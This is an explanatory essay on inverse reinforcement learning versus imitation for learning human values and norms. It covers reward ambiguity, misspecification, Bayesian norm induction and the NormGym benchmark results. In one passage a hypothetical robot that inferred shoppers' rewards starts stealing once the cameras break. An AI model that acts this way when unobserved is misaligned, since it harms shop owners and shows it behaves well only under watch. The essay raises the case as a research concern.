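*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) gives the usual reason for thinking that IRL avoids this problem: it scores whole paths rather than single steps. A linen robot that strays into the service corridor can use its weights for steps and doors to plan a way back, but only if it knows where the corridor leads.

Knowledge of the environment matters more than the reward. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that when actions vary smoothly, as steering angles do, a copy's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system, where disturbances normally die away. The proof covers every method that learns a simple, smooth policy from recordings alone, including IRL if the learner has no further access to the environment.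 More varied demonstrations can prevent the problem. In the paper's simulations, having the policy commit to several actions at a time also helped.

By contrast, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that IRL avoids this exponential growth when the environment's response to actions is known and the true reward is among the candidates considered. An experiment that gives the IRL agent a map of the hospital but gives the imitating agent only footage therefore partly measures the benefit of having the map.

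### Matching how often people do things

In the original environment, the two methods aim at much the same behaviour. Ho and Ermon proved this using the occupancy measure, written ρ(s, a), which records how often an agent is in situation s and takes action a, with later visits counting for less. They considered maximum-entropy IRL that may choose any reward function at all, with no built-in preference for some over others. Reinforcement learning on the inferred reward then produces a policy with exactly the demonstrator's frequencies. Only one policy has those frequencies, because dividing them gives back the probability of each action:

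π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ ρ(s, a′), summed over all actions a′.

A learner that infers a reward and then plans with it ends up with the policy that cloning estimates directly. In the corridor, for example, both methods produced a policy that goes around on 90% of trips.

Exact matching is a poor aim when there is little footage, because the robot would have to avoid every action that the recordings happen to omit. Practical methods therefore match the frequencies approximately, or allow only rewards built from a few features. Ho and Ermon's method trains a network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and trains the agent until the difference is hard to detect. It learns a policy without first working out a reward, and it did much better than competing methods on simulated physical control tasks.

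Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the equivalence also holds in reverse, since anyone can turn a copied policy into a reward by scoring each action with the logarithm of its probability. In the corridor, turning left would score ln 0.9, or −0.11, and going straight on would score ln 0.1, or −2.30. An agent that applies the maximum-entropy formula to these scores turns left 9 times in 10. The reward contains no information that was not already in the copied policy, so the agent would turn left just as often if the detour grew to 10 steps. A reward can carry further than a copy only if it describes behaviour by features that still matter in the new place, such as steps and sleeping patients.

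In an unchanged environment, the choice between the methods depends on whether the reward or the policy is simpler to describe. According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, if the amount of computation is ignored, IRL is preferable when a few features explain the behaviour but the policy is hard to write down. Cloning is preferable when a simple policy fits the behaviour but no available reward would produce it, as in the example of the care robot that has to respect a patient's consent.

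*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that behaviour cloning alone, without an inferred reward, is enough to compare how well different policies would serve the demonstrator's goals, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same.

### What a reward needs in order to transfer

Any advantage of IRL, if there is one, must therefore appear when the environment or the learner's body changes. Researchers call a reward "disentangled" if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics they consider, a definition that *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes from Fu and colleagues. A reward for turning left is entangled with one building's layout. In a new ward with the mirror-image layout, a robot pursuing that reward would miss the patient's door,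 while a penalty for passing sleeping patients would still work.

The learner also needs the right weight for each feature, which one corridor cannot supply. A second corridor can. Suppose that 90% of staff go around when the detour is 6 steps long, and 55% do so in another corridor where it is 10 steps long. The short route is 4 steps long in both, so the maximum-entropy formula gives

2w_step − w_door = ln(90/10) ≈ 2.2

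6w_step − w_door = ln(55/45) ≈ 0.2.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives w_step ≈ −0.5, and then w_door ≈ −3.2. With these weights, the predicted share of staff who would go around an 8-step detour is 77%. If the second corridor had also had a 6-step detour, it would have given the same equation as the first, and more nights of recording would not have separated the two weights.

A copied policy would also predict 77% if the designers gave it the length of the detour as an input and fitted a standard logistic curve to the two percentages. IRL has no advantage at a single junction, because the policy there is as simple as the reward. It should have an advantage in a large building, where the same two weights apply at every junction but a copied policy would need inputs that summarise all the routes ahead.

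Observing an expert in as few as two environments can be enough for the inferred reward to transfer if their dynamics differ sufficiently, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a condition that guarantees transfer even when the learner cannot identify the whole reward. With a limited number of recordings, transfer can only be approximate, so *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it with a margin of error.

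These guarantees depend on the features keeping their meaning, which is often the hardest condition to meet. That condition failed for the robot with rattling wheels, and in the cooking-game study the researchers had to match the features by hand.

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for modelling how people travel, recommends copying behaviour when the system will work in conditions similar to those in its data. It finds reward learning more attractive when some part of the reward plausibly stays fixed while the roads or destinations change, but says that researchers should test whether that part stays fixed.

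### Direct comparisons

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches in changed environments. Its algorithm can choose where the expert gives each demonstration. It first tries every available environment, then picks the one that should reveal most about the weights that are still uncertain. A hospital could use the same idea to decide which ward to film next.

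The algorithm learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the comparison methods, which included imitation and other forms of IRL. Its reward also generalised best to unseen environments. This is good evidence that IRL can transfer well, but the algorithm had the advantage of choosing its environments, and the reduction in demonstrations does not isolate the benefit of learning a reward. The method needs the relevant features to be specified beforehand, and its main guarantees assume an expert who acts optimally apart from a known amount of randomness. If the expert does worse than that, the error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

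Sriraman and colleagues trained language models either to copy recorded answers or by on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes its own answer and a teacher model shows what it would have written at each point. One task was to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after division by 7, with a teacher that the researchers corrupted 20% of the time. The other used school mathematics problems, with the teacher set to choose words much more randomly. On both tasks, distillation did substantially better than copying when the teacher was unreliable and about as well when it was reliable. However, the student still learned to imitate the teacher, so the result favours interactive imitation over copying from recordings and is not evidence for IRL.

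Theoretical work also suggests that learning what makes an answer good could beat copying. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) proves that, for questions that may have many correct answers, a learner can sometimes match the demonstrator's reward even if it cannot learn to copy the demonstrator. For example, a nurse might comfort a patient in dozens of acceptable ways, and a learner need not discover how often she uses each one.

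None of these studies measured ethical or norm-following behaviour. Their tasks had goals such as walking further or getting the right sum. The earlier experiments on generosity and sparing ghosts came closer to ethics, but they did not include a cloned policy. It is therefore uncertain whether the evidence that IRL transfers better than imitation applies to norms.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

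A suitable experiment could use a simulated hospital with several wards:

1. Record people running errands in wards with different layouts, where being considerate takes extra time.
2. Train an IRL agent and a cloned policy on the same recordings, with the same features as inputs.
3. Train a third agent that imitates the recordings but may also practise in the simulator, as Ho and Ermon's method does.
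4. Change the wards by lengthening a detour, moving a patient or giving the agent a noisier body.
5. Have new participants run errands in the changed wards, and ask a separate group which choices are acceptable.
6. Compare each agent's choices with what the participants did and with what the second group accepted.

The third agent would help separate the benefit of having a reward from the benefit of knowing how the environment works. If it did as well as the IRL agent in the changed wards, the reward would have added little. The fifth step supplies the human comparison that the cooking-game study lacked. It needs two groups because people may take a shortcut they would not defend.

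The outcome would probably depend on the norm. The IRL agent should do better if people weigh a patient's sleep against the length of the walk, but the cloned policy may do better if they always go around, however long the detour. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with an important feature missing from the list, since designers of real systems will rarely think of everything that matters.

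## Whether behaviour reveals what people value

An inferred reward will carry over to a new ward only if it comes close to what the staff care about. Fitting the recordings does not guarantee this, because many rewards fit the same behaviour, including some unrelated to anyone's values.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

Suppose a nurse always takes the route she likes best, and always takes a detour to avoid passing a sleeping patient's door. The detour adds 2 steps, so if each step lowers her reward by 1, any penalty above 2 for passing the door explains her choice. A reward of zero for everything also explains it, since all routes then tie. Ng and Russell called this problem "degeneracy" in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and suggested picking the reward that separates the observed behaviour most sharply from the alternatives. This excludes the zero reward, but in the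 nurse's case it would favour the heaviest penalty the designers allow, because a larger penalty widens the gap in reward between the two routes.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change the best route. Adding 10 points for reaching the junction and subtracting 10 for leaving it doesn't change the best route either, because every trip through the junction ends with the same total as before. Researchers call adjustments that cancel out this way potential shaping. A robot could pursue such a reward without behaving oddly, but an engineer who read the reward might wrongly conclude that the staff valued being at the junction.

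Lapses reduce the ambiguity. Under the maximum-entropy model, if someone takes the detour 90% of the time, it is worth about 2.2 points more to them than the short route. A reward of zero for both routes would predict an even split. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, explain that if this model of noisy choice is exactly right, the inferred reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. The behaviour of someone who never slips shows only which policy ranks first. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, mention a finding by Chan and colleagues that observing an irrational person can allow more accurate inference than observing a perfect expert, provided the kind of irrationality is known.

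But the same numbers can fit different explanations of a person's behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that econometricians use nearly the same formula but assume that people always choose what is best for them and act partly on information the observer lacks. They would therefore treat the tenth trip, past the door, as a reasoned choice rather than a slip, though the door's weight would still be −4.2.

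### What people want and how well they pursue it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how far this problem goes. They describe a person as a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns the reward into a policy π:

p(R) = π.

The planner p contains all the person's skill, confusion and bias. An observer sees only the policy π and has to work out both p and the reward R. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows π perfectly and can predict everything the person will do, so watching more of the person's behaviour would add no information.

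"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for any reward function, some planner produces the observed policy π. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output π. The nurse's detour, for instance, has at least three explanations.

| Reading | What the nurse wants | How she chooses | How a robot could help her |
|---|---|---|---|
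| Rational | To let the patient sleep | She takes the best route for her aim | By going around the door |
| Anti-rational | To wake the patient | She takes the worst route for her aim | By rattling past the door |
| Indifferent | Nothing | She goes around whatever her aims are | It cannot, since no outcome matters to her |

All three predict the same walk. The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares such cases to two physical theories that always make the same predictions. Anyone who only wants to predict can use either theory. But the difference matters for a robot that acts on the nurse's supposed wishes, because in one case it lets the patient sleep and in another it wakes the patient.

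The natural reply is that the anti-rational reading is absurdly contrived and we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and argue that it does not help:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can compute the policy by applying one to the other, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself.
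2. "She wants nothing and just does π" adds almost nothing to the policy, so it is close to the simplest explanation possible. So is "she wants to do exactly what she does".
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes very little extra code. Any sensible explanation therefore has a twin that is about as simple and has the opposite values.
4. A sensible explanation also has to describe people's biases in detail, which makes it longer than the degenerate ones.

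Armstrong and Mindermann support the last step with an experiment in which the final digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of those people would have to state how strong the effect was, and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument for this step is informal, and they present the step as a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of a sensible explanation. The third step does not depend on it. Even if the sensible explanation were the simplest, its twin would be almost as simple.

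Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) could explain a person's behaviour by inferring that she wants to do exactly what she does. That explanation copies her policy and writes it as a reward, so a preference for simple explanations could lead IRL back to imitation.

Guessing wrong could lead to a large loss. Whatever policy a machine follows, at least one reward function that fits the behaviour would give that policy a loss at least half as large as the worst possible.

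People nevertheless judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Hardly anyone would suppose, for example, that the nurse is trying to wake the patient and failing every night. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not get from observation alone, and do not treat the theorem as a reason to give up on inferring values. All inference needs some assumptions, but here they determine which actions count as mistakes. A manager who favours white applicants may be acting on a value, or acting against one through bounded ethicality, and a record of the hires is consistent with both.

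Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of the gap between "is" and "ought". That seems only partly right, since what the nurse wants is a fact about her, though a hard one to establish. A machine that learns ethics from behaviour must first infer what people want from what they do, and it faces the gap Hume described only after that.

### The honest shopper and the prudent one

The moral version of the problem does not require anyone to be irrational. Arnold and colleagues describe a shopper with 50 dollars who sees a trinket that costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to her. She can buy it, leave without it, or steal it, and if the shop catches her stealing, she suffers a penalty of 100. (They also charge her 0.1 for each moment she spends in the shop, which we can ignore.) Buying leaves her 30 better off. If the chance of being caught is p, and a thief keeps the trinket even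 when caught, then theft pays on average when

60 − 100p > 60 − 30,

that is, when p is below 30%. If a caught thief had to give the trinket back, the threshold would be just under 19%.

| Chance of being caught | Average gain from stealing | Gain from paying | Self-interested shopper | Honest shopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 30 | Steals | Pays |
| 40% | 20 | 30 | Pays | Pays |
| 60% | 0 | 30 | Pays | Pays |

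Above the threshold, both shoppers pay, and an observer who sees only their purchases cannot tell them apart. Let h be how much a shopper dislikes stealing for its own sake, in dollars. If she pays when the chance of being caught is 40%, we learn only that 20 − h is less than 30, so h is greater than −10. That is consistent with a person of perfect integrity, a person with no scruples, and a person who would value the fun of stealing at $9.

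Below the threshold, self-interested shoppers steal, and a machine that watches them will learn to steal too. Arnold and colleagues point out that this is a problem for learning morality by observation in general, not only for IRL.

IRL can even do worse than copying here. Suppose two robots learn from shoppers in a shop where the chance of being caught is 40%, and then the cameras break. The robot that copied the shoppers keeps paying. The other, which inferred their reward, might have settled on h = 0, which fits the recordings perfectly, and would now start to steal. It could just as easily have settled on a large h and stayed honest, because both values fit the recorded purchases equally well.

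### Watching people in different situations

One remedy is to observe people in more than one environment, as with the second corridor. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that, for people whose choices follow the maximum-entropy model, observing them under two different discount factors can also recover the reward up to a constant. In the shop, the observer could watch what a shopper does when the cameras are off. If she pays when the chance of being caught is 10%, h is more than 20, and if she still pays when there is no chance, h is more than 30. Even this is only a lower limit, so it does not show whether she would stay honest for a thousand dollars.

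Such evidence is hard to collect, because people rarely steal where a researcher can film them, and tempting them to steal would be ethically doubtful. Observing people in more environments also doesn't get around the theorem, because a shopper who wanted the opposite of what she pursued would behave in every shop exactly like a rational shopper who wanted what she pursued.

The calculation also depends on the shopper's estimate of her chance of being caught, which may be wrong. Suppose she believes the cameras are dummies and puts the chance at 5%, when it is really 40%. She steals, expecting to gain $55. An algorithm that assumes she knows the true chance will calculate that she gave up a gain of $30 for an average gain of $20, and infer that stealing itself is worth at least $10 to her. A robot with that reward would steal even when it would gain more money by not stealing, although the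 shopper only wanted a cheap trinket.

The assumption that people choose sensibly works well in some areas. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, researchers applied IRL to 110 million trips from Google Maps and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Drivers usually know roughly where they are going and have little reason to hide it.

### Modelling people's mistakes

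Another remedy is to build the mistakes into the model. Hong and colleagues list several attempts, including methods that infer a person's false beliefs about how a machine responds to the controls. Each requires an assumption about the kind of mistake involved. Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases in general, from demonstrations of similar tasks, and concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge, much as the theorem suggests.

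People also make mistakes because they are still learning. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider someone who is finding out what they like, such as a viewer who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. They assume only that the learner's average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do nearly as well as the learner by assuming that the learner's last choice is best. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much the learner values everything else, because a viewer who now watches only thrillers gives no further clue about whether they prefer comedies to westerns.

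The method that works is close to imitation, since it gives the learner's last action the highest score. To recover the full set of values, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also had to assume that the noise in the learner's choices stays fixed while their estimates of the rewards improve. The averages of the learner's choices then reveal the values. For a new nurse on a ward, the weaker result may be all that is available, and from it a robot could learn what she has learned to do but not what she would trade it for.

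### Asking people and letting them teach

Researchers can't record how people act when unobserved, but they can ask people to compare two courses of action. The questions can cover theft without anyone having to steal, as well as situations that seldom arise. Interpreting the answers still requires a model of how people choose. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the standard one, which has the same form as the formula for experts' ratings of two driving routes, except that it multiplies each score by a number β, which measures how consistently the person picks the better option. If a person picks A 75% of the time, A is better by about 1.1 points if β is 1, but by 2.2 points if the person was in a hurry and β was really 0.5. Designers usually treat β as fixed. The paper proposes varying it, so that answers affected by a bias count for less. That seems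 sensible, but it requires a way to identify the biased answers, and giving them less weight doesn't correct them.

People may also say what makes them look good. The prudent shopper, for example, has good reason to tell a researcher that she would never steal. Sincere answers can be unstable too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed what people said about their values.

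Cooperative IRL is a game by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which a human and a robot share the human's reward. The human can choose actions to teach the robot what she values. For example, a shopper who notices that the till missed a 30-dollar item could walk back and pay for it while the robot watches. If the robot understood that she had no chance of being caught, it would learn that honesty is worth more than 30 dollars to her, which months of ordinary shopping might never show.

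The game makes strong assumptions. The person must know her own reward, which a learner does not. She must also want the robot to learn it, which the shared reward guarantees. Outside the game, someone with no scruples might walk back to the till because a robot was watching. The robot must also know when it is being taught. If it mistakes the nurse's ten-step detour for an everyday choice, it will misjudge how the staff normally weigh the patient's sleep against the extra walking.

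### Learning without a perfect demonstrator

Recent work drops the assumption that anyone in the recordings acts optimally. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask instead for an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short. They keep every reward function r for which

best possible return under r − demonstrator k's return under r ≤ εₖ

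holds for all the demonstrators, where εₖ is the limit for demonstrator k. Each new demonstrator can only narrow the set.

The researchers tested this on a grid of 400 squares with 20 hidden shortcuts. In the harder version, each demonstrator knew only one shortcut, so none of them came close to the best route. The researchers measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short under the learned reward. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. For maximum-entropy IRL, it dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method rewards whatever people do most often, and most of the demonstrators missed most of the shortcuts.

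They also trained a language model on demonstrators who could each use only one of five arithmetic tools. The learned scores ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the maximum-entropy method. The rate would be 50% for a reward that scored every answer the same.

This is encouraging for ethics, where most people are good at some things and poor at others. One nurse may be patient with confused visitors and another scrupulous about medicines. But the method can combine only strengths that somebody in the group has. If all the staff share a prejudice, the recordings contain no example of anyone acting without it.

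The designer also has to set the limits. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues acknowledge that these may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the results. For a route through a grid, the designer can check whether the agent arrives sooner. But to judge how far a nurse falls short of what she values, the designer would already need to know a good deal about her values. The limits are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though they have the advantage of being written down.

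A constant reward also satisfies any limit on how far the demonstrators fall short, because all behaviour earns the same under it. To exclude it, the researchers choose the reward that most favours the demonstrators over some baseline behaviour they assume is much worse.

### When the model of people is slightly wrong

No model of human choice will be perfect, so it matters how much a small error in the model distorts the inferred reward. In the corridor, the distortion can be mild. If the staff think the 6-step detour takes only 5 steps, the true weight of the door is −3.2, but an algorithm that assumes they know the real length will infer −4.2. The inferred weight is off by one step, the same amount as the staff's estimate of the detour.

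Hong and colleagues found that the general answer depends on what one is willing to assume. In the worst case, for any task with continuous actions, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward the algorithm gets badly wrong. To construct such a person, they made the behaviour depart from the model at precisely the actions that happened to be in the recordings, which is unlikely to occur by accident. They then added a smoothness condition. Roughly, once an action has become less attractive as some reward increases, it must not become more attractive again as the reward increases further. Under that condition,

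expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person,

where c measures how strongly the condition holds, and the last term is the average divergence between the model's choices and the person's. Better models of people then give a tighter limit on the error.

They checked this with simulated biases and with ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who took them for experts could easily conclude that they were aiming for somewhere else. As the researchers moved the assumed model from expert play towards the players' real behaviour, the estimate of the pad's position improved steadily. They got the model of real behaviour by training it to imitate the players, so IRL relied on imitation in this experiment. IRL had to infer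 only the pad's position, which is much simpler than a person's values.

Skalse and Abate are much less hopeful. In their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they worked out which departures from the standard models lead to faulty inferences, and in the later one they measure how large the errors can be. Some mistakes are harmless, such as misjudging how noisy people's choices are, which only rescales the reward. But even a slight error in the algorithm's model of how much people discount the future, or of how the environment responds to their actions, may leave the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one.

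Potential shaping explains why. Suppose an algorithm assumes a discount factor of 0.99, and one possible reward function gives 990 points for reaching the junction and takes away 1,000 at the next step. Discounted by 0.99, the loss is worth 990, so the two cancel and the algorithm cannot rule out this reward function. If the person's discount factor is really 0.98, the loss is worth only 980, and each visit to the junction earns a net 10 points. With larger gains and losses, a smaller difference between the discount factors would have the same effect.

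Hong and colleagues also studied errors in the discount factor, and proved that the resulting error in the model grows at most in proportion to them. However, the constant of proportionality can be very large. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, their formula allows a divergence of up to 200. By comparison, the divergence is only 1.8 between two people who choose between the same two actions in opposite ways, one 90 to 10 and the other 10 to 90. The limit falls to 0.16 for discount factors of 0.50 and 0.49, so the guarantee is much more useful for people who are short-sighted than for those who look far ahead.

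The two groups also start from different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best, but Skalse and Abate object that this is rarely true in practice. Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward function, including the odd one about the junction, and accept that a narrower range might avoid some of their results. Designers who allow only weights for steps and sleeping patients' doors would exclude the junction reward, but this helps only if they haven't left out anything the staff value. Skalse and Abate recommend examining learned rewards carefully before relying on them, and combining IRL with other sources of data.

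## Whether agents can learn a community's unfamiliar norms by watching

The corridor recordings leave out the glares and quiet rebukes that would suggest that going around the sleeping patient's door is a norm and not just a habit. Such reactions, called sanctions, help distinguish behaviour that people expect of one another from behaviour that is merely common.

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, count mockery, criticism and exclusion as punishments, along with physical or material harm. They focus mainly on punishment by third parties. A nurse who snaps at a colleague for bumping into her may only be annoyed, but a bystander who objects on a patient's behalf is more likely applying a standard the group shares. Hadfield et al. call an agent normatively competent if it can detect sanctions, work out which behaviour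 caused them and adjust what it does.

### Inferring shared rules from compliance

Even without sanctions, an agent can learn something about norms by noticing when people pass up things they would presumably like. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that do this. The agents assume that everyone else follows a shared set of norms and try to find out which ones. Unlike temporal-logic norm inference, which searches through formulas, they start with a list of 68 candidate rules and give each a probability. After every action they observe, they apply Bayes' rule, which in terms of odds is

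new odds of the norm = old odds × P(action if the norm holds) / P(action if it does not).

They also assume that others choose each action with probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the total reward the action leads to, including a penalty for breaking the norm.

Suppose someone is standing next to an apple on another person's land. In the paper's settings, an apple is worth 1 point, breaking a prohibition subtracts 1, and every candidate rule starts with a probability of 5%. If we look only one step ahead, the choice is as follows.

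| | If there is no norm | If taking the apple is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Value of taking it | 1 | 0 |
| Value of leaving it | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of leaving it | 27% | 50% |

Each time the learner sees someone leave an apple alone, the odds that the norm exists grow by a factor of 0.50/0.27, or about 1.86. The first such observation raises the norm's probability from 5% to 9%, and the tenth raises it to 96%. Once the probability reaches 95%, the learner starts to obey the norm too. If it then saw someone steal an apple, the odds would fall by about a third and the probability would drop to just under 95%.

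Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the method in a game with orchards, private plots and a river that gets dirty. Three experienced agents followed five norms, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river once it was more than 30% dirty. A newcomer learned most of the norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learned norms by trial and error needed millions. But the newcomer had a large head start, because the designers had given it a model of the game and a list of possible rules that included the five norms.

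The newcomer did badly at learning that the farmer had a duty to pay the cleaner. At the end, it gave this duty an average probability of only 40%. The farmer had to chase the cleaner around to pay, and often failed, and the newcomer took these failures as evidence that there was no such duty. An apology or a complaint could have corrected this mistake.

More often, the newcomer accepted too many norms. With five real norms to learn, it learned 83% of them, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real, or roughly four right and nine wrong. Some of the wrong ones overlapped with real norms, because the program updates each rule separately and so cannot discount one when another already explains the behaviour. Others were about things that never happened. For example, the newcomer inferred that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty, because regular cleaning kept the river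 from getting that dirty.

The update rule makes it easy to mistake a habit for a norm. Suppose an action would lose an agent 3 points even if no norm forbade it. The learner expects occasional lapses, so it predicts that agents will avoid the action 95% of the time without a norm and 98% with one. Each time they avoid it, the learner's odds that a norm exists rise by about 3%. But these agents choose whatever they calculate to be best, so they may never lapse, and avoiding the action 194 times in a row is enough to raise the learner's belief in a norm from 5% to 95%. Three agents make 900 choices in 300 steps, so a run that long is possible.

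In another experiment, three agents started with no norms to learn. Each tried out rules it thought might hold, the others took this as evidence that the rules did hold, and the group converged on shared norms. An agent that learns this way may therefore help create a norm it believes already exists. Many of the norms in the experiment served no purpose, such as a ban on moving while facing east.

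None of these experiments included sanctions, which Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say would provide both evidence of a norm and a motive to obey it. In the apple example, suppose bystanders object to 8 in 10 violations of a real norm, but to only 1 in 50 acts that break no norm. A theft followed by an objection then multiplies the odds of a norm by about 27, so two such incidents raise the probability from 5% to over 97%. A theft that nobody objects to divides the odds by about 7. Two reprimands are therefore stronger evidence than ten silent refusals, but somebody has to break the rule before the learner can see them.

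### NormGym

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tests whether current AI models can use such evidence. Each model controls a newcomer in a simulated café with five to nine other agents. The newcomer has an errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The café also has a hidden rule that agents are physically able to break. An agent that breaks it gets a red cross for one step and loses 20 points, twice the reward for completing a goal.

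The rules are deliberately arbitrary, so that a model cannot pass by recalling ordinary manners from its training data. There are 50 of them, in four families:

- **Access (12 rules):** for example, nobody may leave by the left door.
- **Procedure (11 rules):** for example, nobody may move on two turns in a row.
- **Coordination (16 rules):** for example, the queue for the counter must zigzag.
- **Allocation (11 rules):** for example, the colour of an agent's shirt determines which door it must use.

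The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café and writes down its best guess at the rule as it goes. At least one other agent doesn't know the rule either, so the newcomer can see someone else being punished. The researchers then freeze its final guess and run six tests, three in the café with new starting positions and three in another building, such as a library. To pass, the newcomer must finish its errand without breaking the rule. In every test, the shortest route breaks the rule, so a planner that ignores norms always fails.

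| Who or what took the test | Passed in the café | Passed in a new building | Errands completed in the café, violations ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human result for each rule | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning, best network | 12.7% | 2.0% | 16.0% |

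GPT-5.6 Sol passed more than twice as often when it knew the rule, so most of its failures came from not working the rule out. The human figure uses only the best result for each rule. Fifty people tried two rules each from a set of 25, so about four people tried each rule. The figure shows that people can solve the tests, but not that the average person would beat Claude Opus 5.

The models also had different strengths. Claude Opus 5 passed 67% of the café tests on queues, compared with 21% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better on allocation, by 48% to 30%. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed none of the tests on procedure. These models were available in September 2026, and newer ones may do better.

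The reinforcement-learning networks practised each rule for a million steps, but mostly learned to stand still. Without penalties for violations and collisions, the better network completed 98% of its errands in the café but passed 9% of the tests. With the penalties, it waited on more than half its turns, and in a fifth of its tests it did nothing but wait. Because an agent can reliably avoid sanctions by doing nothing, Li, Zhang and colleagues also required the newcomer to finish its errand.

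The main comparison leaves out IRL, constraint inference and policies cloned from the other agents, so it cannot show which of these methods learns norms best. If its states recorded only positions, standard IRL would have had trouble learning some of the rules, such as a ban on moving twice in a row, which depends on the previous turn.

### Copying everything and finding the rule

A newcomer might pass the tests by copying the others, without working out any rule. To check for this, Li, Zhang and colleagues took eight rules on which GPT-5.6 Sol had passed every test and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, either leaving by the same door or pausing after every move. Breaking the habit brought no sanction. GPT-5.6 Sol still passed every test on six of the eight rules, and the researchers report that it never named the habit as the norm.

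It did worse on the other two, both of which forbade a particular door. In one, it took the pauses as a sign that agents were queueing and giving way, and missed the ban.

The test is weaker evidence against imitation than it may seem. The scoring still counted only violations of the real rule, so a newcomer that copied both the pauses and the right choice of door could have passed. For those rules, the main evidence that the model was not copying everything is what it wrote about its beliefs. The researchers also tested only one model, and only on rules it had already mastered.

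*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with *NormGym*, measured such copying directly and found a lot of it. In the experiment, a small language model joins two others that are discussing exam questions. The others share their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages follow a hidden rule, one of 48, such as including a lightning symbol or writing "plok" instead of "therefore". Otherwise they reply "No response." The newcomer largely failed to learn the rules with only a memory of past discussions, so the researchers added a second model that studies the discussions and edits the newcomer's messages to fit.

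They then gave individual members of the group habits that carried no sanction. The better an editing model followed the real rule, the more of these habits it copied. One model correctly identified the lightning symbol, but its description of the rule also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". Versions of the editor that looked specifically for what had led to exclusion copied somewhat less, but the problem remained.

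Copying a harmless habit can be sensible for someone who does not know which details matter. Young children do it too, but research that Wynn and colleagues cite found that they copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside. To give copying a downside for the models, Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer's replies to 200 words and gave the others long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. The models were told about the limit but kept copying. With the best editing model, both correct answers and compliance with the rule fell by more than half.

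One version of the editor was told to match the patterns in the transcripts and, as expected, it copied habits. But the versions told to find the rule behind the exclusions also copied habits. The two studies used different models and different measures. NormGym's score excludes harmless extra copying, which Wynn and colleagues counted.

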